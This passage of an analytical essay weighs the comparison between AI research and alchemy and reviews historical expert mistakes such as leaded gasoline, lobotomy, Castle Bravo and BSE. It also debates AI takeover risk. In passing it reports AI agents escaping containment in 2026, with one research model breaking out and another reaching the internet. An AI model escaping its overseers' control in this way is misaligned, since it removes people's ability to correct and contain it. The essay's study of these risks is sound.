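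Much of the support comes from historical cases. Alchemists in 1100 might have offered half a dozen plans for making gold, and none would have worked. Doctors who believed in the four humors could not have cured rabies. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page on the book's website, adds a recent case. The company OceanGate fitted its tourist submersible, the Titan, with sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. OceanGate had no theory for judging which readings were dangerous, so it kept diving. In June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to treat their own measurements the same way.

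Suppose each of the six plans has a 20% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. But suppose instead that all six depend on the same theory, which has a 25% chance of being right, and that each plan works 80% of the time if the theory is right and never if it is wrong. Each plan still has a 20% chance by itself, but the chance that at least one works drops to about 25%. Even if one of the six would work, someone has to pick it out before using it.

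If every alchemist in Europe had endorsed the same recipe for gold, their agreement would have been a common-cause error. A consensus among AI researchers that superintelligence is safe would likewise be worth little if it formed before they knew how to test the claim. On this argument, the first condition of the two-condition test would have to include some evidence that the field had matured.

That consequence is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares too. If AI researchers are alchemists, their fears deserve less trust, as do their reassurances. An alchemist needs no theory to admit that he has no idea what a flask will do, so he is believable when he says so, but he is less believable when he says that it will almost certainly explode. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus (2025) considers this premature in *The Case for AI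 Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal magazine Lawfare. The field's immaturity is a good reason for caution, but it is hard to see how it could also justify such an exact figure.

### Physicists who grow bombs

Yudkowsky and Soares treat expert disagreement as further evidence that AI research is immature. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for founding modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, they write, roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe.

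Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disagreement among scientists is usually reassuring. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because building one requires a detailed understanding of how it works. AI developers don't need that understanding of their systems, because they grow them through training instead of designing the inner workings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes imaginary physicists who can grow bombs in the same way, making larger explosions each year while still arguing about how the bombs work. In this scenario, two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn that the radiation will kill distant civilians, and the remaining third call this ridiculous. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should let these physicists keep growing bombs.

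The alchemy comparison explains well how a field can be both powerful and confused. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker. Physicists agreed about what would happen if governments used a nuclear weapon as intended, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a machine will do something its makers did not intend. Experts in mature fields also disagree about rare accidents and the future. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that widespread disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and say only that it fits an immature field better than a mature one.

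A test of AI research's maturity should use something other than agreement among researchers, such as a record of correct predictions. Otherwise, critics could treat disagreement as a sign of immaturity and agreement as a sign that researchers share a mistake, as alchemists did.

### What alchemists actually did

Historians of science have spent the past forty years revising the view, assumed in these arguments, that alchemists were bunglers who never learned. Lawrence Principe (*The Secrets of Alchemy*, 2013) and William Newman (*Newton the Alchemist*, 2018) have read the laboratory notebooks and repeated some of the experiments. They argue that people did not distinguish between alchemy and chemistry before about 1700, and they use the old spelling "chymistry" for both.

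Alchemists had reasons for expecting to make gold. According to a common medieval theory, metals form underground from two ingredients called mercury and sulfur, which were not quite the ordinary substances of those names, and differ in the proportions and purity of the two. If so, alchemists could turn lead into gold by correcting the mixture. Miners who found silver in lead ore could take that as a sign that lead was already changing into silver underground.

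Alchemists' recipes could also be accurate when they looked like nonsense. Principe tried to make a yellow "glass of antimony" from a recipe published around 1600 under the name Basil Valentine. He got only gray lumps from pure modern chemicals. When he used ore from eastern Europe, as the recipe suggested, he got the golden glass. The ore contained a little quartz, which the reaction needed, though Basil Valentine did not know why the recipe worked.

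Secrecy made such checking hard. Alchemists hid substances behind code names and wrote procedures as stories about dragons and kings. Some wanted to protect trade secrets, and others feared what would happen if their knowledge spread. In 1676 Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, published an account of a special mercury that grew hot when mixed with gold. Isaac Newton wrote to the secretary of the Royal Society that the mercury might lead to something that could not be made public without "immense damage to the world", and that he hoped Boyle would keep quiet.

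Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy and spent decades on experiments in it, though Synced's report on Rahimi's speech credits him with helping to end alchemy. He and Boyle were both able and careful, yet both were wrong about what furnaces and acids could do to a metal. This makes the comparison with AI research more worrying than if alchemists had been incompetent or careless, because a field can go wrong for centuries even with very good people in it.

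### A law against making gold

In January 1404, under Henry IV, England's Parliament banned alchemy's central project, the making of precious metals, then called multiplication. The law, which became known as the Act against Multipliers, made it a felony to "multiply gold or silver" or to practice the craft of multiplication.

The statute against alchemy is a single sentence with no stated reason. Later writers often say that Parliament feared a successful alchemist, who could have wrecked the currency or paid for an army. That is possible, since Henry had seized the throne in 1399 and was fighting rebels, but a simpler worry about counterfeit coin explains the act just as well. It therefore isn't safe to cite it as an early case of a government banning a technology because it might work.

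Henry VI, who was badly in debt, licensed several alchemists in the 1440s and 1450s to work despite the ban, so in practice the king decided who could try to make gold.

Parliament repealed the act in 1689, through a law listed as the Royal Mines Act 1688. The official reasons were mining and foreign competition. According to the law's preamble, people who had become skilled at refining metals and extracting gold and silver from ore were taking their skills abroad for fear of prosecution. Any gold or silver they produced in England now had to go to the Mint at the Tower of London, which would pay its full value.

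Boyle, who campaigned for the repeal, had another motive. Principe shows in *The Aspiring Adept* (1998) that Boyle believed he had seen lead turned into gold. Newton told the philosopher John Locke in 1692 that he thought Boyle had secured the repeal for the sake of a particular recipe. So the most eminent expert on the question had a personal interest in the repeal and was wrong about the science. The repeal probably helped miners, and luckily it did no harm, because chemical transmutation is impossible. Nobody can count on the same luck with superintelligence, which most of its critics oppose because they think it is possible.

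### How well the comparison fits

Alchemists had a false theory of metals, whereas AI researchers have no general theory of why the numbers inside a model produce the behavior they do, even though they know exactly how they train it and can read every number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", that of training a program to predict a very large body of data.

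Interpretability research tries to find out how a model works from the numbers inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one model answered particular questions. When it wrote rhyming verse, it chose the rhyme before composing the line. When it added 36 and 59, one set of pathways estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. So researchers can sometimes detect when a model's account of what it did is wrong. But their technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and explaining one answer doesn't show what goals the model will pursue in a new situation. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that researchers may see a problem without being able to fix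 it.

AI researchers are much better than alchemists were at predicting at least one quantity, a model's *loss*. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

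In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in a regular way as the amount of computation *C* grows:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α, with α about 0.05 and *C*₀ a constant.

Increasing the computation tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Such relationships are called *scaling laws*. In 2023 OpenAI used one to predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. No alchemist could make a comparable prediction. But the law is an observed pattern without an agreed explanation, like the cycles Babylonian astronomers used to predict eclipses without a theory of gravity.

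People care more about what a model can do than about its loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he says it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the second stage, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That omission matters because OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's data by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase).

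The pace of progress has been just as hard to foresee. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. By the formula above, if computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss shrinks by the same proportion, so each year's drop should be smaller than the last.

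This doesn't refute the scaling law, which relates loss to computation for a given way of training and doesn't predict when someone will find a better method or fix an old problem. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim it is proved. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces.

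Measures of capability, like loss, show signs of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four such measures and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A government that had relied on the earlier trends would have expected more time.

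AI research resembles alchemy more closely in its secrecy. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's figures "took some consideration" because they show competitors where the company stands, and Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share such data. Kaplan still published Anthropic's curve twelve days later, and most alchemists were less open than that. Even so, the two companies' numbers are hard to compare, because each depends on the test data and on how the model splits up text. An outsider who tries to repeat a result may lack a detail that nobody wrote down, as Principe lacked an ingredient when he worked with antimony.

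Patronage shaped both alchemy and AI research. Princes signed contracts with alchemists, set deadlines and sometimes punished failure as fraud; the Duke of Württemberg hanged one, Georg Honauer, in 1597. Augustus the Strong of Saxony locked up the young alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger to make him produce gold, but in 1708 got porcelain instead, which proved profitable. Investors in AI companies also pay for future results. Both kinds of patron have more use for a researcher who promises success than for one who asks for another twenty years to study the theory.

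AI research differs from alchemy in what it has produced. Alchemists made acids, dyes and medicines but never turned base metals into gold, their best-known goal. AI researchers have been trying to build machines that reason, and they have made progress. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold-medal score. As a way of building capable systems, deep learning is more like Watt's steam engine, which worked before thermodynamics could explain it, than like alchemy.

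AI research does resemble alchemy in its work on alignment, but alchemists had a way to check their results. A goldsmith could use fire or acid to tell within hours whether a metal was gold. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model will stay harmless once it is more capable than the people testing it.

### Can an immature field succeed anyway?

Some of the strongest replies to Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention alchemy but attack the premises the comparison supports. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu dispute that there will be only one attempt. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that a long range of intermediate systems lies between an AI that is powerless and one that could take over the world. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which nobody can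 simply switch off but which can't conquer the planet. They expect engineers to encounter such AIs, see what goes wrong and correct it.

They add that AI has improved this way so far. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, models became far more obedient to their users, although nobody discovered a theory of alignment. OpenAI released the models, noticed problems and patched them. Cars and airplanes became safer in the same way.

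OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this argument mixed support. The research model that broke out in July did not cause a catastrophe, and the company iterated by stopping some of its training and changing its procedures. But another agent reached the internet by September, so the first round of corrections had not solved the general problem. Whether correction keeps up depends on how fast the models improve, and the loss data suggest that they are improving faster.

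Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. They say Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behavior by an AI as evidence of alien drives, but say that an AI that behaves well may be playing a role. By the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. A theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence can't be tested until it is too late to matter. Albergotti (2025) likewise wrote in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that there was really no way to disprove the book.

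The charge of being untestable is fair against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die. It is much less fair against their premise that the field is immature, because researchers could test that premise by publishing predictions about new models. If those predictions were usually right, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up the comparison with alchemy. Failed predictions would support the comparison but wouldn't show that a disaster was coming.

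Albergotti suggested that the models' unpredictability might be more of a weakness than a danger, because businesses could not trust them with anything very important. That looked plausible in September 2025. Fourteen months later, an unpredictable system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and its unpredictability didn't matter because a computer could check the result. People can use a technology they don't understand when such checks exist, which gives companies a reason to build stronger models whether or not anyone learns to explain them.

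Kraus finds historical analogies informative but warns that they can mislead, especially when a technology has no clear precedent. Comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons gives a frightening answer, but one can also point out that nuclear weapons descend from explosives, while AI descends from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also criticizes the book's fictional disaster, in which a company trains an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, does no real safety testing and faces no regulation. Events in 2026 partly support this criticism. When an AI did help to solve the problem, companies were already testing their models and pausing training, and governments had passed some laws, though these efforts have not kept every model contained.

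The cases in the book also have a selection problem. Making gold by chemistry was impossible, so every plan was bound to fail. Rabies is a better test, and it partly contradicts the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from it. Louis Pasteur successfully treated a boy for rabies in July 1885, before anyone knew what a virus was. He knew about germs, which put him well ahead of a doctor who believed in humors, but he could not see or isolate the cause of rabies and was a long way from a mature theory of it. He succeeded because he could try the vaccine on dogs first.

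Much of the dispute is about whether weaker AIs can serve as test subjects for stronger ones. Kraus thinks they might, if capabilities grow gradually and each generation helps researchers make the next one safer, and he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect a sharp break. They answer that an AI too weak to kill anyone operates under different conditions from one that could, so relying on tests of the weaker one is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Engineers have landed spacecraft on Mars, several of them on a first attempt, but they could use Newton's physics to predict how conditions there would differ from those on Earth. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a superintelligence would differ from the models they can test.

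## What do past mistakes by confident experts show?

We may learn little about modern scientists from the failure of alchemists, who worked without research journals or controlled trials. But twentieth-century experts had both and still made confident mistakes, five of which are documented well enough for historians to see how they happened. In a sixth case, experts correctly calculated that a weapon would not destroy the world.

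### Leaded gasoline

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous. When the US Surgeon General asked about the danger to the public, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

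*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) follows the dispute through the letters of the people involved. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. By late summer 1924, the contract required the bureau to submit its papers for "comment, criticism, and approval" to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and DuPont had set up to sell the additive. That October, five of the 49 workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Newspapers called the product "looney gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned it. Midgley, who had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters to show that it was harmless.

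The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline for 20 May 1925. A representative of Ethyl described the additive as an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, said that a factory might control the hazard but a whole country could not. Most of the public health experts disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton and thought it unfair to ban the additive without proof of harm.

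Some of those experts kept their doubts private. Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial hygienist in Ohio, wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* vouching for the additive's "complete safety" while secretly working as a consultant for Ethyl. In a letter to a government official, he agreed that lead was undesirable in the human body but feared that restricting it would stop progress. Readers of the editorial took this judgment about values for a finding about health.

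Public suspicion was strong enough that Ethyl suspended sales until a committee of eminent university scientists had investigated. Hamilton saw this as great progress, because scientists would now decide instead of manufacturers. The committee took seven months and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities. It found "no good grounds" at present for a ban, but warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further studies under the Surgeon General. Congress never did, and Ethyl paid for the later research, which its own scientist, Robert Kehoe, carried out.

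It took about fifty years to correct the mistake, partly because scientists could not detect the harm. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, researchers could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, credits the geochemist Clair Patterson, who adapted an instrument from the atomic bomb project, and Herbert Needleman, who in 1979 linked lead in children's teeth to poorer learning in the classroom. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recalls that even when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a health-based limit in 1972, the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public. American refiners began selling unleaded gasoline widely in the mid-1970s mainly because lead ruined catalytic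 converters, and the agency ordered a rapid phasedown of lead from 1986. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths worldwide to the additive.

Wider public involvement would probably have helped. New York City's ban on leaded gasoline lasted more than three years, and in 1925 ordinary citizens were more cautious than most of the experts. But they were afraid of what had happened in the factory, and only specialists like Henderson foresaw the slow poisoning that did most of the damage. Companies also misled the public. William Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* describes how executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative to lead. Voters who believed them would have thought that rejecting lead meant giving up better cars.

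### Lobotomy

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating mental illness by destroying connections in the front of the brain. He thought obsessive ideas came from nerve circuits that had become fixed, although the nerves themselves looked normal. The historian Kotowicz points out that this made the theory impossible to check. Earlier surgeons had expected to find visible damage in patients' brains, and they lost their reason to operate when pathologists found none. Moniz expected no visible damage, so the same finding could not count against his theory.

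Moniz reported that a third of his first 20 patients had greatly improved, a third had improved a little and a third had not changed. He typically sent them back to their asylum within ten days and did not follow them up. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* quotes a 1937 paper in which he called the operation "always safe" and mentioned no adverse events.

José de Matos Sobral Cid, a psychiatrist, ran the asylum that Moniz's first patients came from, so he saw them after their operations. He found them diminished and called Moniz's theory "pure cerebral mythology". He refused to supply any more patients, which Moniz put down to jealousy.

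Other surgeons repeated the operation and broadly confirmed Moniz's results. But Swayze notes in *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)* (1995) that these early studies had no control groups. Nobody could therefore tell how many patients would have improved without surgery. Doctors also lacked good measures of success, and a patient who had lost all initiative could count as a success because he was quiet. Torkildsen explains in *Lessons to be learnt from the history of lobotomy* (2022) that patients' IQ seemed to stay the same and that many needed less restraint, so lobotomy did well on the measures available.

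Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949. According to Kotowicz, the recommendation of two Swedish specialists, Herbert Olivecrona and Gösta Rylander, decided the award. A year earlier, Rylander had quoted a mother who said her daughter's soul was "in some way lost" after the operation. Also in 1949, a twelve-year follow-up of Moniz's second group of patients found relapses, epileptic seizures and a high rate of early deaths.

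*Controversial Psychosurgery Resulted in a Nobel Prize* (Jansson, 1998) defends the award. Jansson is a psychiatrist who spent two decades on the assembly that gives the prize. He writes that doctors in the 1930s had no effective treatment for schizophrenia and restrained violent patients with straitjackets and long baths. He cites a follow-up of 9,284 patients in England and Wales, of whom 41% had recovered or greatly improved and 4% had died. He is right that the alternatives were grim, but the 41%, like Moniz's figures, doesn't show what would have happened to similar patients without the operation. A better treatment did more to end lobotomy than better evidence about it did. Psychiatrists largely stopped using it for schizophrenia after chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for the condition, arrived in 1952.

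More public involvement in decisions about lobotomy would probably have made things worse. Torkildsen attributes much of the operation's spread to the American neurologist Walter Freeman's talent for exciting the public and the press. Some patients wanted it too, and Raz (2014), in *Interpreting lobotomy*, quotes one who begged for a third operation. Giving each patient a firm right to refuse would have protected people better than a vote.

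### Two calculations about bombs

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked other physicists on the American bomb project whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air. If that released enough heat to set off fusion in the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, a year after the first explosion. A nuclear reaction can spread through air only if it produces energy faster than the burning air loses it as radiation. The physicists did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate that favored ignition. Even then, the air lost energy faster than the reaction produced it at every temperature. They concluded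 that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex, that it lacked a good experimental basis and that more work was "highly desirable". Governments have since exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere without igniting it.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They knew that neutrons would split the lithium-6 in the fuel and produce tritium, which would then fuse and release a great deal of energy. They treated lithium-7, more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, producing more tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat,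 and one of the crew died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, stress that the people who made this error were serious physicists who knew the stakes were high.

Apart from luck, the two calculations differed in purpose. Konopinski and his colleagues asked whether disaster could happen even under assumptions that favored it, so moderate errors in their numbers would not have changed the answer. The designers of Castle Bravo needed a best estimate, which depended on including every important reaction. A worst-case calculation can also fail if it leaves something out, and Konopinski and his colleagues acknowledged in their 1946 report that air might burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analyzed.

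No physicist seems to have warned about lithium-7, and the mistake came to light only when the bomb exploded. The public could not have spotted it either. But the Marshall Islanders had a good reason to object whatever the yield, because the bombs were going off near their homes. In April 1954 they petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States carried on. However, a frightened public might have blocked the first atomic test for fear of igniting the atmosphere, a danger that did not exist.

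### BSE

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The government asked four scientists under the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood to advise on it. None of them specialized in this family of diseases. Their February 1989 report relied on an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign that it infected people. They judged the risk to humans remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

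Ministers repeated the reassurance and seldom mentioned the warning. In May 1990, newspapers reported that a cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could cross to other species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. This was no better evidence of safety than Midgley washing his hands, because the disease takes years to appear. The government's chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely.

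Richard Lacey, a microbiologist in Leeds, called for the slaughter of infected herds and feared that Britain might lose much of a generation. A parliamentary committee accused him of drawing sensational conclusions from incomplete evidence.

In 1990 the government set up a research unit in Edinburgh to look for changes in the related human disease. The unit eventually found ten unusual cases, mostly in young people, and on 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The human form of BSE has killed 178 people in Britain, so Lacey was right that BSE endangered people but greatly overestimated how many would die.

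The public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and feared an alarmed overreaction, so they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. The campaign also weakened the real precautions. The law had banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food since 1989, but people who thought the rule was only for show did not enforce it rigorously.

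In this case the public needed to hear Southwood's full conclusion, but didn't need a vote. Shoppers could then have decided for themselves whether to eat beef despite a remote risk of a fatal disease, and avoiding it would have been a small sacrifice. Some schools stopped serving beef in 1990 without waiting for scientists to agree.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence. The year before, researchers in his Cambridge laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but almost all the protons missed, so the process used much more energy than it produced.

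Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. Within weeks he thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard did not know which element would do this and spent years on the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, had a reactor running four years later.

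Rutherford was right about the method he described but wrong to treat it as the only one. He may also have been less sure than he sounded. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford had privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on atomic energy. A public debate in 1933 would not have improved the forecast, although one outsider, H. G. Wells, had been ahead of the physicists. He described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read.

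### Four kinds of error

The five mistakes had different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Kind of error | Where it occurred | What it could look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mechanism | Castle Bravo, Rutherford, BSE | A system causes harm in a way nobody had thought to test for |
| Conflict of interest | Leaded gasoline | Developers fund or control the research on their own models |
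| No feedback | Leaded gasoline, lobotomy | Harm appears slowly, or tests measure the wrong thing |
| Reassurance for political reasons | BSE | A government that wants to win a race plays down a warning |

AI could suffer from all four. A missing mechanism is the hardest to guard against because honest experts can overlook it and their calculations won't reveal it. Predictions about AI also depend on much more than knowledge of AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the dispute over whether human-level AI would transform society to differing beliefs about history and technological change, which technical training cannot settle. Rutherford knew more about nuclei than anyone, but his forecast also depended on what other people would invent.

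Conflicts of interest are easier to spot, and the usual remedy is to rely on independent scientists, but the 1925 committee shows the limits of this remedy. Although its members did not work for Ethyl, they had only seven months, and the company took over the research after they reported. Independent scientists judging a superintelligence would need to monitor it for as long as it was running.

Lack of feedback may be more dangerous with AI than it was with lead or lobotomy. Those did terrible damage for decades, but scientists survived to measure it. After an AI disaster, there might be no one left to do so. Surgeons judged lobotomy patients by how manageable they were, and a test that rewards an AI model for seeming cooperative could mislead the model's makers in the same way.

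The official expert reports on leaded gasoline and BSE both included the right warning. The 1925 committee wrote that conditions very different from those it had studied might arise, and Southwood's group described what being wrong would mean. The people who used the reports kept the conclusions but dropped these caveats. Under the two-condition test, a government could likewise drop the conditions from a consensus statement that called superintelligence safe under certain conditions.

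The public would have been most useful where somebody had a reason to distort the truth, as in the disputes over gasoline and beef. It could have done little about errors that came from a mechanism nobody had thought of. Publics have also made many mistakes themselves, and in the case of lobotomy the public shared the experts' enthusiasm.

### Why a list of errors proves little

Such cases can be used to argue that today's experts are probably wrong too. The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Many philosophers had argued that a theory that predicts and explains well must be at least roughly true. Laudan replied with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light travels through an invisible ether. He suggested that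 for every successful theory we still think describes real things, one could find half a dozen that did not. Philosophers drew the pessimistic induction from this, and Vickers's 95% rule is meant to answer it.

P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender objected in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004) that neither side can reach its conclusion without knowing how common true theories are to begin with. They compare success to a medical test. Suppose every true theory succeeds and 5% of false ones do too. If 500 out of 1,000 theories are true, then 500 true theories and 25 false ones will succeed, so a successful theory is very likely true. If only one is true, it will succeed along with about 50 false ones, so a successful theory is almost certainly false. In both cases a historian could write a long list of successful theories that turned out to be wrong. Nobody knows the real proportion,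 so Magnus and Callender recommend looking at the evidence for particular theories instead of judging science as a whole.

The same objection applies to the five mistakes. Five errors would mean a failure rate of 25% if experts had made 20 comparable confident judgments, but 0.1% if they had made 5,000. The list is also a biased sample, because people write books about lobotomy and not about the many operations that worked as surgeons expected.

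Estimating a failure rate for expert judgments would first require deciding which judgments are comparable. All scientific claims would be too broad a class, so it would be better to count only claims that a powerful new technology will not cause a disaster, made before anyone has used it on a large scale. No one has a complete list of those. Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that the American bomb physicists got one major thermonuclear calculation right and another wrong. He doesn't infer that the risk of igniting the atmosphere was 50%, but he thinks people should not stake their future on that level of reliability. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they do show that excellent physicists can get such a calculation wrong.

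### Dissenters are usually wrong too

Stories about expert error tend to have a hero who saw the truth, such as Henderson or Sobral Cid. This is another selection effect, because historians look for dissenters after a consensus has collapsed, and few people remember those who attacked a consensus that held. Teller reasonably asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and it could not.

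Yudkowsky is a dissenter with a long record of predictions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reviews some of his early ones. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since proved central to progress.

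The post describes its own examples as cherry-picked, says that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and notes that he was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction. It also agrees that the risk from AI deserves very serious attention. It argues that people should not accept his probability of doom just because it is his. His arguments could still be sound, and anyone who wants to reject them has to show what is wrong with them.

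Some invented numbers show how much a dissenter should change an outsider's mind. Suppose that 5% of confident expert communities are wrong. Suppose too that some prominent critic always objects when they are wrong, and also objects 90% of the time when they are right. Then the existence of a critic raises the chance that the experts are wrong only from 5% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 5.5%.

Now consider a rarer kind of critic, a specialist with no stake in the outcome who can say how the harm would occur and why the experts' studies would miss it. If such a person comes forward in 80% of the cases where the experts are wrong and 10% of those where they are right, the chance of error rises to

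(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

Henderson met that description in 1925, and so did Sobral Cid, except that he was a professional rival of Moniz. A 30% chance that the consensus is wrong still means that the dissenter is probably wrong. But when the possible harm is large and further study takes little effort, that chance is more than enough reason to wait for the study. Teller's colleagues took his question seriously, and doing so required only some calculation.

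### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and his co-authors offer a sounder way to learn from past mistakes, and it does not require anyone to believe that experts are usually wrong. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

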